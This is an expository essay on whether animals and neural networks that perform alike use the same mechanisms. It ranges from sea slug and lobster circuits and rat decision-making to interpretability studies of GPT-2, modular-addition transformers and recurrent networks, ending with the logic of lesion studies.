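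The last row comes from a later experiment by the same two researchers, summarised in *Melibe and Dendronotus Dynamic Clamp paper* (Sakurai, 2017). Curare is a plant poison that blocks some of the chemical connections between neurons. Sakurai and Katz used dynamic clamping to replace Si3's blocked connections with artificial ones. In this technique, a computer reads a neuron's voltage, works out how much current a real connection would have passed, and injects that current immediately. The rhythm came back at once. Curare might have blocked other connections too, but this result shows that the loss of Si3's connections had stopped the rhythm.

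They also used artificial connections to rewire the Dendronotus circuit like the Melibe one. The Dendronotus neurons then fired in bursts, as Melibe neurons do under curare. Dendronotus neurons can therefore run at least the part of the Melibe circuit that works without Si3, so the differences between the two species' cells do not make their different wiring unavoidable.

How surprising this is depends partly on whether the two slugs inherited swimming from a common ancestor. Sakurai argues that they probably did, because both belong to a group in which every family has some species that swim this way. But the title of the earlier work calls the behaviours "analogous", a word biologists often use for convergent traits. *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) reports that the scattered distribution of swimming across a much larger group of sea slugs suggests a good deal of similarity that did not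 come from a common ancestor. If left-right swimming evolved separately in Melibe and Dendronotus, it would be convergence built from inherited neurons, and different wiring would be less surprising.

Even then, a researcher who knew that the species were related, had corresponding neurons and moved in the same way would have had good reason to predict, wrongly, that they used the same circuit. The problem doesn't seem limited to this pair. Gunaratne, Sakurai and Katz (2017), in *Variations on a theme*, compared connections between corresponding neurons in several sea slug species and found that they could not predict the wiring from the neurons' common origin, the species' behaviour or their evolutionary relationships.

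It is not clear why the circuits diverged. ScienceAlert quotes the researchers' suggestion that some neurons in one of the species may have taken on extra functions, which favoured a change in their connections. It also mentions the possibility that neither arrangement is better and the wiring drifted.

### Many settings for one rhythm

Circuits can also vary within a single species. Much of neuroscientists' modern interest in degeneracy, where different structures do the same job, comes from work on a circuit that moves part of the lobster's stomach. In a simplified description, the circuit contains a pacemaker and two other types of neuron, LP and PY. The pacemaker fires a burst that inhibits the other two. When the inhibition ends, they rebound and fire, LP first and then PY, before the pacemaker starts again.

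Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated 20,250,000 versions of this circuit. They gave each of its seven connections five or six possible strengths, which makes 135,000 combinations, and tried every combination with 150 different trios of model neurons. About a fifth of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. They compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the lengths of the bursts and of the gaps between them. A total of 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of those simulated, fell within the lobsters' range on every measure.

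The output ruled out nearly 98 per cent of the settings, but the remaining circuits still varied widely. They included all 150 trios of neurons. Six of the seven connections ranged from absent to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed. The seventh, from LP to PY, was nearly always weak or absent.

Matching the output more strictly still did not identify the mechanism in this model. When Prinz and colleagues picked one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and looked for others within 10 per cent of it on every measure, they found a group of 633, and most connection strengths still covered the full range across that group.

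A simulation can show which circuits would work, but not which ones lobsters have. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to re-examine the conclusion that real circuits vary this widely. Prinz and colleagues also acknowledge that real circuits must keep working when chemical signals change the properties of their neurons, which might rule out many of the settings that succeed in the simulation.

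Later work suggests that circuits that behave alike under normal conditions may behave differently under stress, which could help tell them apart. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes 100 models of the same circuit with similar rhythms but different settings. When the researchers changed the settings at random, some models kept their rhythm through larger changes than others did. All of them kept their rhythm better when the connections changed than when the neurons' own electrical properties did. Similarly, in *Tritonia*, another sea slug, differences in one connection don't affect normal swimming but help determine whether an animal can still swim after an injury.

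### Rats that reach the same score differently

Rhythmic movements are very different from the learned tasks that psychologists use to compare species. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for differences of this kind in a task that takes rats two to five months to learn. On each trial, a rat hears about 50 very short tones in 1.3 seconds, each from the left or the right and either high or low. In some blocks of trials, the rat has to turn towards the side that played more tones and ignore their pitch. In the others, it has to ignore location and turn right if most of the tones were high, or left if most were low. If 30 of 52 tones come from the right but only 20 are high, the correct response is right in a location block and left in a pitch block.

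The rat therefore has to add up one kind of evidence and keep the other from influencing its choice. Pagan and colleagues worked out how a network of neurons could do this. They describe the activity of all the neurons at one moment as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. In recordings from the frontal cortex of seven rats, the activity related to the coming choice moved along a nearly straight line while the tones played, towards one end before a right turn and towards the other before a left turn. The position on this line could represent the running total of the evidence.

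A running total must stay the same between tones, so the theory assumes that activity at any point on the line stays there, and that activity pushed off the line returns to it. Mathematicians call this a line attractor.

In a simplified version with only one sideways direction, a tone pushes the activity a distance p along the line and a distance q to the side. The sideways part dies away, but as it does so, the connections among the neurons turn each unit of it into a further movement a along the line. The tone's total effect is p + a × q. To solve the task, the network needs this effect to be larger when the tone's location (say) is relevant than when it is irrelevant. Write Δ for the relevant value minus the irrelevant one, and a bar for the average of the two. Then:

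Δ(p + a × q) = Δp + ā × Δq + q̄ × Δa

The three terms on the right are the three solutions. The first is direct input modulation, in which context changes how far a tone pushes the activity along the line. The second is indirect input modulation, in which context changes the sideways push. The third is selection vector modulation, in which the tone arrives in the same way but the network uses the sideways push differently.

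For example, suppose that p, q and a are 0.3, 1 and 0.6 when location is relevant, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 when it is not. A tone then moves the total by 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Direct input modulation contributes 0.2 of the 0.7 difference, indirect input modulation 0.2 and selection vector modulation 0.3.

The equation holds for any numbers, and the same algebra works with many sideways directions, so Pagan and colleagues can say that every network that solves the task combines these three solutions. The proof requires that activity follows a line attractor, that the effects of small pushes scale with their size and add together, and that the line points in the same direction in both contexts. The last condition nearly holds in the rats, whose lines differed by only 1.6 degrees on average. In a study of another brain area in monkeys, the line rotated between contexts, which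 adds a fourth term to the equation.

The result is algebraic. It provides coordinates for describing rats, but researchers still have to find out where each rat lies and whether any two differ. They can't tell from accuracy alone. Pagan and colleagues built artificial networks with different mixtures of the solutions, and all of them performed the task much as rats do. The networks' activity, averaged over trials, also looked like the rats'.

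Pagan and colleagues found that averaged neural activity in the rats was strikingly similar to that of macaques that had learned a visual version of the task in an earlier study. They suggest that the mechanisms may therefore be similar enough for research on each species to inform the other. But they also showed that artificial networks using any mixture of the three solutions can produce this pattern, so we can infer little from the similarity about whether rats and monkeys solve the task in the same way.

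### A difference in timing

Pagan and colleagues found a better measure in how quickly context takes effect. With direct input modulation, a relevant tone immediately moves the running total further than an irrelevant one does. With either of the other two solutions, the two tones at first move the total equally, and the difference appears only as the sideways activity dies away.

This should affect the rats' choices. If half of the remaining sideways activity dies away every 200 milliseconds, a tone played one second before the rat chooses will have produced 97 per cent of its eventual difference between contexts by the time of the choice, while one played 100 milliseconds before will have produced only 29 per cent. A rat that relies on the slower solutions should therefore distinguish relevant from irrelevant evidence well early in the trial and badly near the end, whereas a rat that uses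 direct input modulation should do equally well throughout.

The tones came at random moments, and most of the rats completed more than 120,000 trials, so Pagan and colleagues could estimate how much the tones in each twentieth of a second influenced each rat's choices. The 18 rats they compared varied considerably. In some, the difference in this influence between contexts was almost constant, and in others it shrank towards the end of the trial. The recordings from the seven rats varied in a similar way. A single rat could use a fast solution for location and a slow one for pitch, or the reverse. The researchers analysed only sessions in which a rat was right at least 70 per cent of the time, so poor performance doesn't explain the variety.

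The theory predicts that if context takes effect slowly in a rat's neurons, its influence on the rat's choices should shrink towards the end of the trial. Pagan and colleagues measured the neural effect with tones from the first half of each trial and the behavioural effect with tones from the second half, so that quirks in the same tones could not create a match. The correlation was −0.73. The theory predicts a negative correlation because a rising neural curve should go with a falling behavioural one.

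This is good evidence for the theory, though it rests on 14 points, two from each of seven rats. The correlation was −0.71 for location and pitch separately, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard with seven rats. The measure also distinguishes only fast solutions from slow ones. It can't show whether a slow rat changes the signals that reach its frontal cortex or how the frontal cortex processes them, and a very rapid change in processing could look like direct input modulation.

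Some of the differences might also come and go within one animal. Tamvacakis and colleagues report that fewer than 30 per cent of *Pleurobranchaea* sea slugs swim when provoked on a given day. The same slug may swim on one day and not on another, so a change within one animal can look like a difference between individuals. Pagan and colleagues combined each rat's sessions to estimate its behaviour, so their main results don't show whether a rat keeps the same solution for months. The link between timing in the neurons and timing in the choices would be informative whether or not it does.

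If rats of the same strain, trained on the same task by the same automated procedure, solve it in different ways, common descent can't guarantee a shared circuit. It is still a reason to expect some similarity, since the slugs inherited corresponding neurons and the rats all seem to keep a running total in the frontal cortex. But a researcher who puts the prior probability of a shared mechanism at 0.60 because two species are closely related needs to say how finely the mechanism is described. That figure might be too low for the types of neuron involved and far too high for the connections between them.

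The rats also show that behaviour can reveal a difference that does not appear in scores. Pagan and colleagues used signature testing: they knew what to look for because they had first worked out from a mathematical theory what each solution implied. This took an enormous number of trials, and a psychologist who gives a chimpanzee 300 trials could not measure such a subtle difference.

### Whether the animals share an algorithm

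One could object that all these cases describe the animals in too much detail. Two people can both add in columns although no two of their neurons connect in quite the same way, so perhaps the slugs, the lobster circuits and the rats differ only in how they implement a common algorithm. This objection is useful only if the coarser description rules something out. "Both slugs alternate between left and right" is true, but it only restates their behavior.

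Describing a mechanism as a series of steps works best for the lobster models. In nearly all the successful circuits, the pacemaker fires and inhibits the other neurons, which then rebound in a fixed order. Changing a connection's strength usually changes a constant in this process without changing the steps. However, the circuits share these steps partly because Prinz and colleagues gave every model a pacemaker that fires in bursts by itself. Some successful circuits also lacked connections that others had, so they differed in wiring as well as connection strength.

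The reply works only partly for the slugs. *Pairing cellular and synaptic dynamics into building blocks of rhythmic neural circuits* (Scully, Bourahmah and colleagues, 2024) describes both swim circuits as combinations of the same two building blocks. One is a pair of neurons that inhibit each other and so take turns firing. The other is a pair in which one neuron excites and the other inhibits. In computer models, each pair can produce a rhythm by itself, even though neither of its neurons can. This description excludes an animal with a pacemaker like the lobster's. It is still not known how the blocks work together in a living slug.

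But the shared description leaves out which neurons do which job, so someone who knew only that both slugs use these building blocks could not predict that blocking Si3's connections would slow the rhythm in one and abolish it in the other. The two species may well have the same mechanism if the aim is to explain how a slug can swim without a pacemaker, but they have different mechanisms if the aim is to predict the effects of damage or a drug.

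For the rats, the reply holds at one level but not the next. All of them seem to add up the relevant tones, hold the total and turn according to the result. This is a real algorithm, which excludes alternatives such as deciding on the last few tones alone. But the rats differ in how they keep the irrelevant tones out of the total. Filtering a tone as it arrives involves different steps from filtering it while the network settles, and the two methods affect the rat's choices differently. By Pylyshyn's standard, such differences in behaviour are evidence that two systems are not strongly equivalent, even when their scores are the same.

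One could still argue that the rats run one algorithm with different settings, since the three solutions blend into one another and most rats probably use a mixture. Lotem and Halpern similarly propose that people and pigeons remember order through one process with different settings. In such cases, it may be more useful to measure how far apart two animals are on a scale than to ask whether their mechanisms are the same.

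## Circuits of networks trained on the same task

Researchers can read off every connection in an artificial network and repeat a trial exactly with one signal changed, neither of which they can do with a rat's frontal cortex. They can also train hundreds of networks on one task from different random starting weights and check whether the networks arrive at the same mechanism. If networks with the same design and training often arrive at different mechanisms, equal scores are poor evidence that a network and an animal use the same mechanism.

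### How researchers find a circuit

Suppose a language model continues "1 2 3" with "4", and a researcher wants to know which parts of the model are responsible. She needs a contrast prompt that is as similar as possible but lacks the feature she is studying, such as "8 1 4", which also has three numbers but not in order. She runs the model on both prompts and stores the activity of every part. Then she runs it on "1 2 3" again, but replaces the activity of one attention head with that head's activity on "8 1 4". If the model no longer favours "4", the head probably carries information about the order. She can also put the head's activity from "1 2 3" into a run on "8 1 4", to see how far this restores the model's preference for "4". Researchers call such swaps activation patching, although some use the term only when the swap restores the answer.

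Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, used such swaps to find whole circuits in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. With 117 million weights, the model is tiny by current standards, so the results are now of historical interest, but the method is easy to follow. The model had to continue ordered sequences of numerals, number words or months. Each sequence was mixed with other words, as in a list of people born in successive months with the last month missing.

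A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Lan and colleagues measured how far the logit of the right answer exceeded that of the last item in the prompt. They started with all 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks, which are layers of ordinary units that process each position separately. Working backwards from the last layer, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its average on contrast prompts. They restored a part, and kept it in the circuit, only if replacing it pushed the difference in logits below 80 per cent of its original size. They then went forwards and backwards through the layers until they could remove nothing more, and pruned the connections between the remaining parts in a similar way.

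The remaining circuit has to do the task while the rest of the model runs on contrast activity. For example, if the whole model's score for "4" is 5 points higher than its score for "3", the circuit's score for "4" has to be at least 4 points higher.

### Shared parts in one model

The numeral circuit contains 14 heads, the number-word circuit 19 and the month circuit 13. All three share eight heads, and the number-word circuit includes all but one of the numeral circuit's heads.

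Some of the shared heads have fairly clear roles. When a prompt contained months in order and numerals in random order, head 4.4 (layer 4, head 4) linked months to earlier months but did not link the numerals. Head 7.11 passes information about the sequence to the last position. Head 9.1 attends to the latest item and promotes its successor. For numerals from 1 to 97, its top five outputs included the next numeral 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the average head. Feed-forward block 9 seems to do most of the final step, because the model's top prediction usually changes there from the last item in the prompt to the next item in the sequence.

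Lan and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. The scores are percentages of the whole model's performance:

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81 | 48 | 114 |
| Number words | 87 | 81 | 104 |
| Months | 44 | 32 | 80 |
| Indirect objects | −7 | −16 | −9 |

The circuit in the last row, which identifies who received something in a sentence, serves as a control. Its failure to continue sequences shows that not every working circuit can do so. A score can exceed 100 because some heads outside a circuit normally make the right answer less likely.

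The amount of overlap depends on how one measures it. The numeral circuit continues months better than the whole model, but the month circuit does less than half as well as the whole model on numerals. Shared heads can also differ in importance between tasks. Removing head 0.1 from the otherwise intact model reduced performance by 5 per cent on numerals and by 92 per cent on number words. This head is in all three circuits, but that is little evidence of how the model handles sequences, because the head seems to detect repeated tokens in general, and the prompts repeat the same phrases.

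"The same part" can mean literally the same head only within one model. Lan and colleagues looked for counterparts in Llama-2-7B, a larger model from 2023, and found a head that links items only when they are in order and another that promotes successors. They matched parts by what they do, unlike the sea slug researchers, so the similar jobs are partly a result of the matching. The two models seem to share some steps, but a third important head in Llama-2-7B had no clear role, and that model needed most of its feed-forward blocks.

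### The clock and the pizza

Networks that learn only one small task allow a cleaner comparison. In modular addition, a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, and another had attention fixed to always give both numbers the same weight.

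Both networks learned to represent the numbers as points on circles. The point for a number a is

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k sets how far round the circle each number lies from the one before. If p is 12 and k is 1, the points lie 30 degrees apart, like the hours on a clock face.

The network with ordinary attention adds the two angles. Angles are not directly available to it, so it has to use the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

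cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

This method, the clock algorithm, requires the network to multiply one input by another, which attention can do. For 8 + 6, the angles are 240 and 180 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is 2.

The network with fixed attention can't multiply in this way. Instead, it averages the two points, which gives their midpoint. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies inside the circle at 210 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 420 degrees again, so the answer is still 2. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and the lines for different sums divide it into slices, hence the name "pizza". To double the angle, the network needs only absolute values. For example, |cos θ| − |sin θ| rises and falls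 roughly in step with cos 2θ, and two simple units can produce an absolute value, one responding to positive inputs and the other to negative ones.

For one circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these logits:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both are highest for the right answer, but the pizza's logits also depend on how far apart the two numbers are. On the 12-hour clock, all of these sums equal 2:

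| Sum | Difference | Clock's logit for 2 | Pizza's logit for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is its centre. The pairs 11 and 5, and 1 and 7, have the same midpoint, so a single pizza can't distinguish the three pairs, and this weakness can be used to identify it.

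The weakness has little effect on the network's answers because the network uses several circles with different values of k. In one trained network the values were 3, 17 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 29 are almost opposite each other on the circle with k = 3, so the pizza algorithm's extra factor is only 0.08 there, but it is 0.44 and 0.39 on the other two circles, which is enough to help. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with only one circle, it got 33 per cent of the sums right, compared with 91 per cent with three.

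The algorithms still differed in their logits. One measure runs from 0 to 1, and a low value means that the right answer's logit depends mainly on the difference between the two numbers. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. A second test measured how the logits responded to small changes in the representation of each number. A network that uses only the average of the two representations should respond the same way whichever number changes, and the one with fixed attention nearly did.

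For single circles in that network, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the logits, and the clock formula for 75 per cent. Researchers who had considered only the clock formula might have been fairly satisfied with its fit.

Small changes in design can determine which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues found that the learned algorithm switched sharply between clock and pizza as they varied attention strength and network width. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used more complex methods that did not involve circles.

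### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm after all. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after an old result about identifying a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

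This doesn't work directly for 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use looser lists. Each unit's input rises and falls like a wave as one of the numbers increases. If the wave completes 17 cycles over the 59 numbers, it has nearly the same height at 0, 7 and 14, and also at 52 and 45, which are 7 and 14 steps back from 0. The unit is therefore active for a family of numbers that are close together when counting in sevens. Units with other frequencies pick out other families, and the right answer is the number that all the families share.

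The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the network has m frequencies, its logit for a candidate c is roughly

cos(2πf₁(a + b − c)/p) + … + cos(2πfₘ(a + b − c)/p)

For the right answer, every cosine is 1 and the total is m. For a wrong answer, some of the cosines will usually be well below 1, which lowers the total. Suppose we want the right answer's total to exceed every other total by more than m/10, with a probability of at least 0.9 if the frequencies are random. McCracken and colleagues prove a formula by which five frequencies are enough for p = 59, and nine are enough for a p a hundred times larger. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew with p at about this logarithmic rate.

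As further evidence, they replaced the activity of individual units with fitted waves. Networks with one to four layers usually remained perfectly accurate, though the later layers of transformers needed waves that depended on a + b as well as on a and b separately.

McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits differ, but compare them to two programs for breadth-first search, which explores a network by visiting all of a point's neighbours, then all of their neighbours, and so on. One program may store its points in a queue and the other in a linked list, and their machine code may look very different, but both run the same search.

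The comparison is fair up to a point. Their abstract algorithm does more than restate the task, because it excludes some ways of doing it, such as memorising all 3,481 sums or adding normally and then subtracting 59. It also explains why clock and pizza networks can both do the task with a handful of frequencies. But it doesn't predict that a pizza network's logits will shrink when two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because the formula above leaves out the factor responsible. Predicting which sums will fail if one circle is damaged requires knowing whether the network is a clock or a pizza.

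Pylyshyn's proposal to compare how the work grows with the input doesn't settle the question either. Every sum passes through the same layers, so neither algorithm takes longer on some sums than on others. Whether the networks share an algorithm depends on whether multiplying two inputs and averaging them count as different steps or as different ways to carry out one step. Both answers are defensible, but a researcher has to choose one before claiming that two networks, or a network and a brain, share an algorithm.

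### Equal scores with different dynamics

Recurrent networks, which neuroscientists often use as models of the brain, can also solve the same task in several ways. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 networks on each of three timing and memory tasks. In one task, a network received two pulses separated by a delay and had to report which was stronger. Some networks held the strength of the first pulse in a nearly constant pattern of activity. Others held it in activity that cycled through a loop, with a different loop for each strength. Both kinds did well on the delays and strengths they had trained on, but with longer delays and stronger pulses, the output of a network that used loops began to oscillate.

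In another task, networks received a "ready" pulse and then a "set" pulse, and had to produce their own pulse after the same interval had passed again. One network went through the same series of states in both waiting periods, and the set pulse moved it back to an earlier point in the series. If the set pulse came too late, the network reached the end of the series and responded before it arrived. Another network used separate states for the two periods and did not make this mistake.

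Turner and colleagues reduced each network's behaviour to a small diagram of its states and the inputs that move it from one state to another. The 400 networks trained on each task produced only a few different diagrams. Activity on ordinary trials partly predicted which diagram a network would have. Testing a network outside its training range is a form of signature testing. Researchers could do the same with animals, although an animal may start to learn from the new trials.

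An earlier study of thousands of recurrent networks concluded nearly the opposite, that networks differ in the geometry of their activity but mostly share the underlying computation. Turner and colleagues think the results differ because of the choice of tasks and because they tested networks with unexpected inputs. Networks can also share some features of a mechanism and differ in others. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, 20 networks learned to switch between four rhythms. All 20 used a distinct population of units for the slowest rhythm but differed in how the three faster rhythms shared units. To change rhythm, they used different mixtures of three methods: activating other units, shifting the average level of activity, and changing the relative timing of units so that some oscillations cancelled out.

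When networks do share a mechanism, it may be because of how researchers train them. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) studied a task like the one Pagan and colleagues gave rats. They trained 40 networks in the standard way, with different starting weights, and all 40 kept the running total along a line of nearly steady states.

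They then trained another network with a penalty for resembling one of the first 40:

total error = task error + λ × similarity

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. Similarity is how well a weighted sum of the new network's activity predicts the old network's. If the new network were instead penalised for being predictable from the old one, it could escape the penalty by copying the old solution in a few units and filling the rest with irrelevant activity. Researchers can repeat the procedure, penalising each new network for resembling all previous ones.

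The penalised networks also learned the task, but they stored the total in oscillating activity rather than along a line of steady states. In a memory task, they also stored the information without settling into steady states. Some did better than the standard networks in difficult conditions outside the training range.

The agreement among the 40 standard networks was therefore evidence of what this kind of training favours rather than what the task requires. Qian and Pehlevan point out that a large population of networks trained on the rats' task covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with recordings from the rats. This weakens the argument that a brain and a network must have converged because the task leaves them few options. Brains might still use none of the penalised solutions, which arose only because researchers rewarded the networks for being different. But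 recordings show that activity in animals' brains can change a good deal while they hold something in memory, so steady states aren't obviously a better guess about how brains do the task.

### Two mechanisms for learning from context

Similar differences occur in transformers that learn from their prompts. Given a few examples of a pattern, a language model can often continue it without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this in a two-layer transformer trained to predict the next symbol in sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one.

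Suppose the sequence so far is A B A C A B A B A. One strategy is to count symbols and guess A, because five of the nine are A. A better strategy is to count what has followed A. B has followed it three times out of four, so the network should give B a probability of about 0.75. A third strategy is to recognise which of the training chains produced the sequence and use the probabilities learned for that chain. If B follows A 80 per cent of the time in that chain, the network should give B a probability of 0.80. The network can recognise the chain from the frequencies of either single symbols or pairs, so there are four strategies in all.

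Gibson and colleagues found all four, at different stages of training and for different numbers of chains. They traced the circuits by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. Networks that looked up what had followed the current symbol used an induction head. Those that recognised the chain from pairs of symbols had a different circuit, which built a representation of the chain from the whole sequence and used it to adjust processing in later layers.

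Networks trained on few chains learned to recognise them, while those trained on very many learned the general method and kept it. With an intermediate number, a network first learned the general method and later replaced it with recognition, so examining it early and late in training would have revealed different mechanisms. Given a long sequence from a familiar chain, both methods give nearly the same predictions, because the observed frequencies approach the true ones. A sequence from a new chain distinguishes them, because a network that has only memorised its chains predicts it badly.

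Even that test may not always distinguish the circuits. Gibson and colleagues built a minimal model of the recognition circuit and found that, with certain designs, it could also predict sequences from new chains as well as possible. In principle, two transformers could generalise equally well with different circuits. The result rules out the idea that all in-context learning must work the same way, but it comes from tiny networks on an artificial task, so it doesn't show which mechanism a large language model uses.

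### Testing whether a network implements an algorithm

Activation patching shows that a part of a network matters, but not what it contributes. In causal abstraction, a stricter test, the researcher proposes an algorithm and predicts the result of each activation swap.

In the task where a subject should respond after AB but not after BA, AA or BB, one possible algorithm uses two variables. F records whether the first stimulus was A, and L records whether the last was B. The subject responds if both are true. The researcher proposes that one group of units in a network holds F and another holds L. She runs the network on AA, where only F is true, and on BB, where only L is true. The network responds to neither. She then runs it on AA again, but gives the second group the activity that group had on BB. If she is right, this makes L true while F stays true, so the network should respond.

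She repeats this for every variable and every pair of sequences. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If this accuracy is 1, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network: it correctly predicts the effect of every swap even though it leaves out most of the network's detail.

The result depends on the sequences she uses. If she tests only AB and BA, F and L are always both true or both false. If a group of units is active after AB and silent after BA, she could label it "A came first" or "B came last", and no swap between these two sequences would show which label was right. Adding AA and BB removes this ambiguity, as it does in behavioural tests.

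However, more inputs are not always available. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on simple logical functions, including exclusive-or, in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. The two inputs have only four possible combinations, so the researchers could test them all. The network had just three units in each of its two hidden layers, so they could also check every possible circuit.

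One of several ways to compute exclusive-or is to check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second", and answer yes if either is true. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on one network, and both passed with a perfect score, each in several places in the network. When they started from circuits instead, they found many that reproduced the network's answers without error, and several consistent ways to interpret the units in a single circuit.

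Different explanations of one network can be compatible, since they may describe it at different levels, as with the clock and the pizza. Méloux and colleagues deliberately looked for explanations that conflict. Those they compared concerned the same behaviour and simplified it in the same way, but made different claims about the steps or where in the network they took place.

Exclusive-or is an extreme case because it has only four inputs and yes-or-no answers, which give a wrong algorithm few chances to fail. A richer task would give it more chances, but nobody can check every circuit in a large model. Researchers usually test a few algorithms on a sample of swaps, so even if one scores perfectly, another that they didn't think of might too.

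Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. Researchers could stop expecting a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network. They could also adopt stricter criteria, or require several kinds of evidence to agree. The first option may be good enough for repairing a network. It is less helpful for comparing a network with a person, because both could pass the test for one algorithm and still work differently. Such a comparison needs to include rival algorithms and show that at least some of them fail.

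Still, intervening in a network can distinguish mechanisms that recordings cannot. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, studied two ways a network could solve the rats' task: context may change the incoming signals, or change how the network uses them. They realised that the second requires an intermediate stage between the input and the decision. The activity of that stage should rise and then fall after each tone, unlike activity that represents the tone itself or the running total. Across 3,892 trained networks, the amount of this extra activity had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how much a network relied on the second mechanism.

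But Zhang and colleagues also showed that their measure can fail. Adding activity that played no part in the computation disrupted the measure, and brains probably contain plenty of activity that is irrelevant to any given task. They also built two networks that had the same activity but used different mechanisms, so no measure based on activity alone could tell them apart. They conclude that researchers may also need to know the connections between neurons and to disturb the activity.

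A simpler case shows how this is possible. Suppose units X and Y always carry the same signal in two networks, but the output depends only on X in the first network and only on Y in the second. Recordings from the two would be identical, but silencing X would stop the first network from performing the task and have no effect on the second.

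## What lesions and ablations can show

Neuroscientists study damaged brains for the same reason a researcher would silence X in those two networks. If an animal can no longer do a task after losing part of its brain, they infer that the part was necessary, and usually that it helped to do the task. A group of parts is sufficient if the system can still do the task with every other part disabled. Lan and colleagues required roughly this of their circuits in GPT-2.

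A small invented network shows how these inferences can go wrong. It should respond after AB but not after BA, AA or BB. Units X and Y each output 1 after AB and 0 after the other sequences, while a third unit, P, always outputs 1. The network responds if

X + Y + 2P ≥ 3

| Units removed | Total after AB | Total after BA, AA or BB | Responds to AB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| X | 3 | 2 | Yes |
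| Y | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| X and Y | 2 | 2 | No |
| P | 2 | 0 | No |

If units X and Y can each produce a behaviour without the other, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the behaviour. A researcher who tests one unit at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters. Testing pairs would reveal this redundancy, but redundancy can involve more than two units, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs and about 481 million groups of five.

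Removing P also abolishes the behaviour, but P can't help to tell the sequences apart because its output is the same after every one. It only raises the total enough for X or Y to bring it to the threshold. Tests of sufficiency are no easier to interpret, because P is sufficient when combined with either X or Y.

### Single and double dissociations

Testing the network on a second task helps distinguish a part like P from one with a more specific function. If the network's other abilities also depend on P, removing it will impair all of them. Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when a patient does much better on one task than on another after brain damage.

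If damage impairs one task but not another, the two tasks may still use the same parts. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee who walks normally but can't run properly. Walking needs the knee too, but puts less strain on it.

A double dissociation requires two patients with opposite impairments, such as the well-known pair Bullinaria (2005) describes in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. Patient KT read every regular word and made-up word correctly, but only 47 per cent of irregular words, such as "pint". Patient WB read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. Many researchers concluded that the brain has separate modules, one that applies spelling rules and another that looks up whole words.

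Two opposite impairments can also come from different amounts of damage to one shared resource. Suppose light damage leaves patient A with 60 per cent on task 1 and 90 per cent on task 2, while heavy damage leaves patient B with 40 per cent on task 1 and 10 per cent on task 2. A does better on task 2 and B does better on task 1, but A scores higher than B on both. This could happen if performance on task 1 falls early and then levels off, while performance on task 2 holds up for longer and then drops sharply. Ruling out this explanation requires A to score higher than B on one task and lower on the other.

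Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, questioned whether even that would establish separate modules. He examined a network that read words aloud by way of their meaning. As Bullinaria describes it, the network had learned 40 words. Connections led from letters through hidden units to units for features of meaning, and "clean-up" units then adjusted an approximate meaning towards the right one. Concrete words had more features than abstract words, so they benefited more from the clean-up, while abstract words relied more on the connections from the letters.

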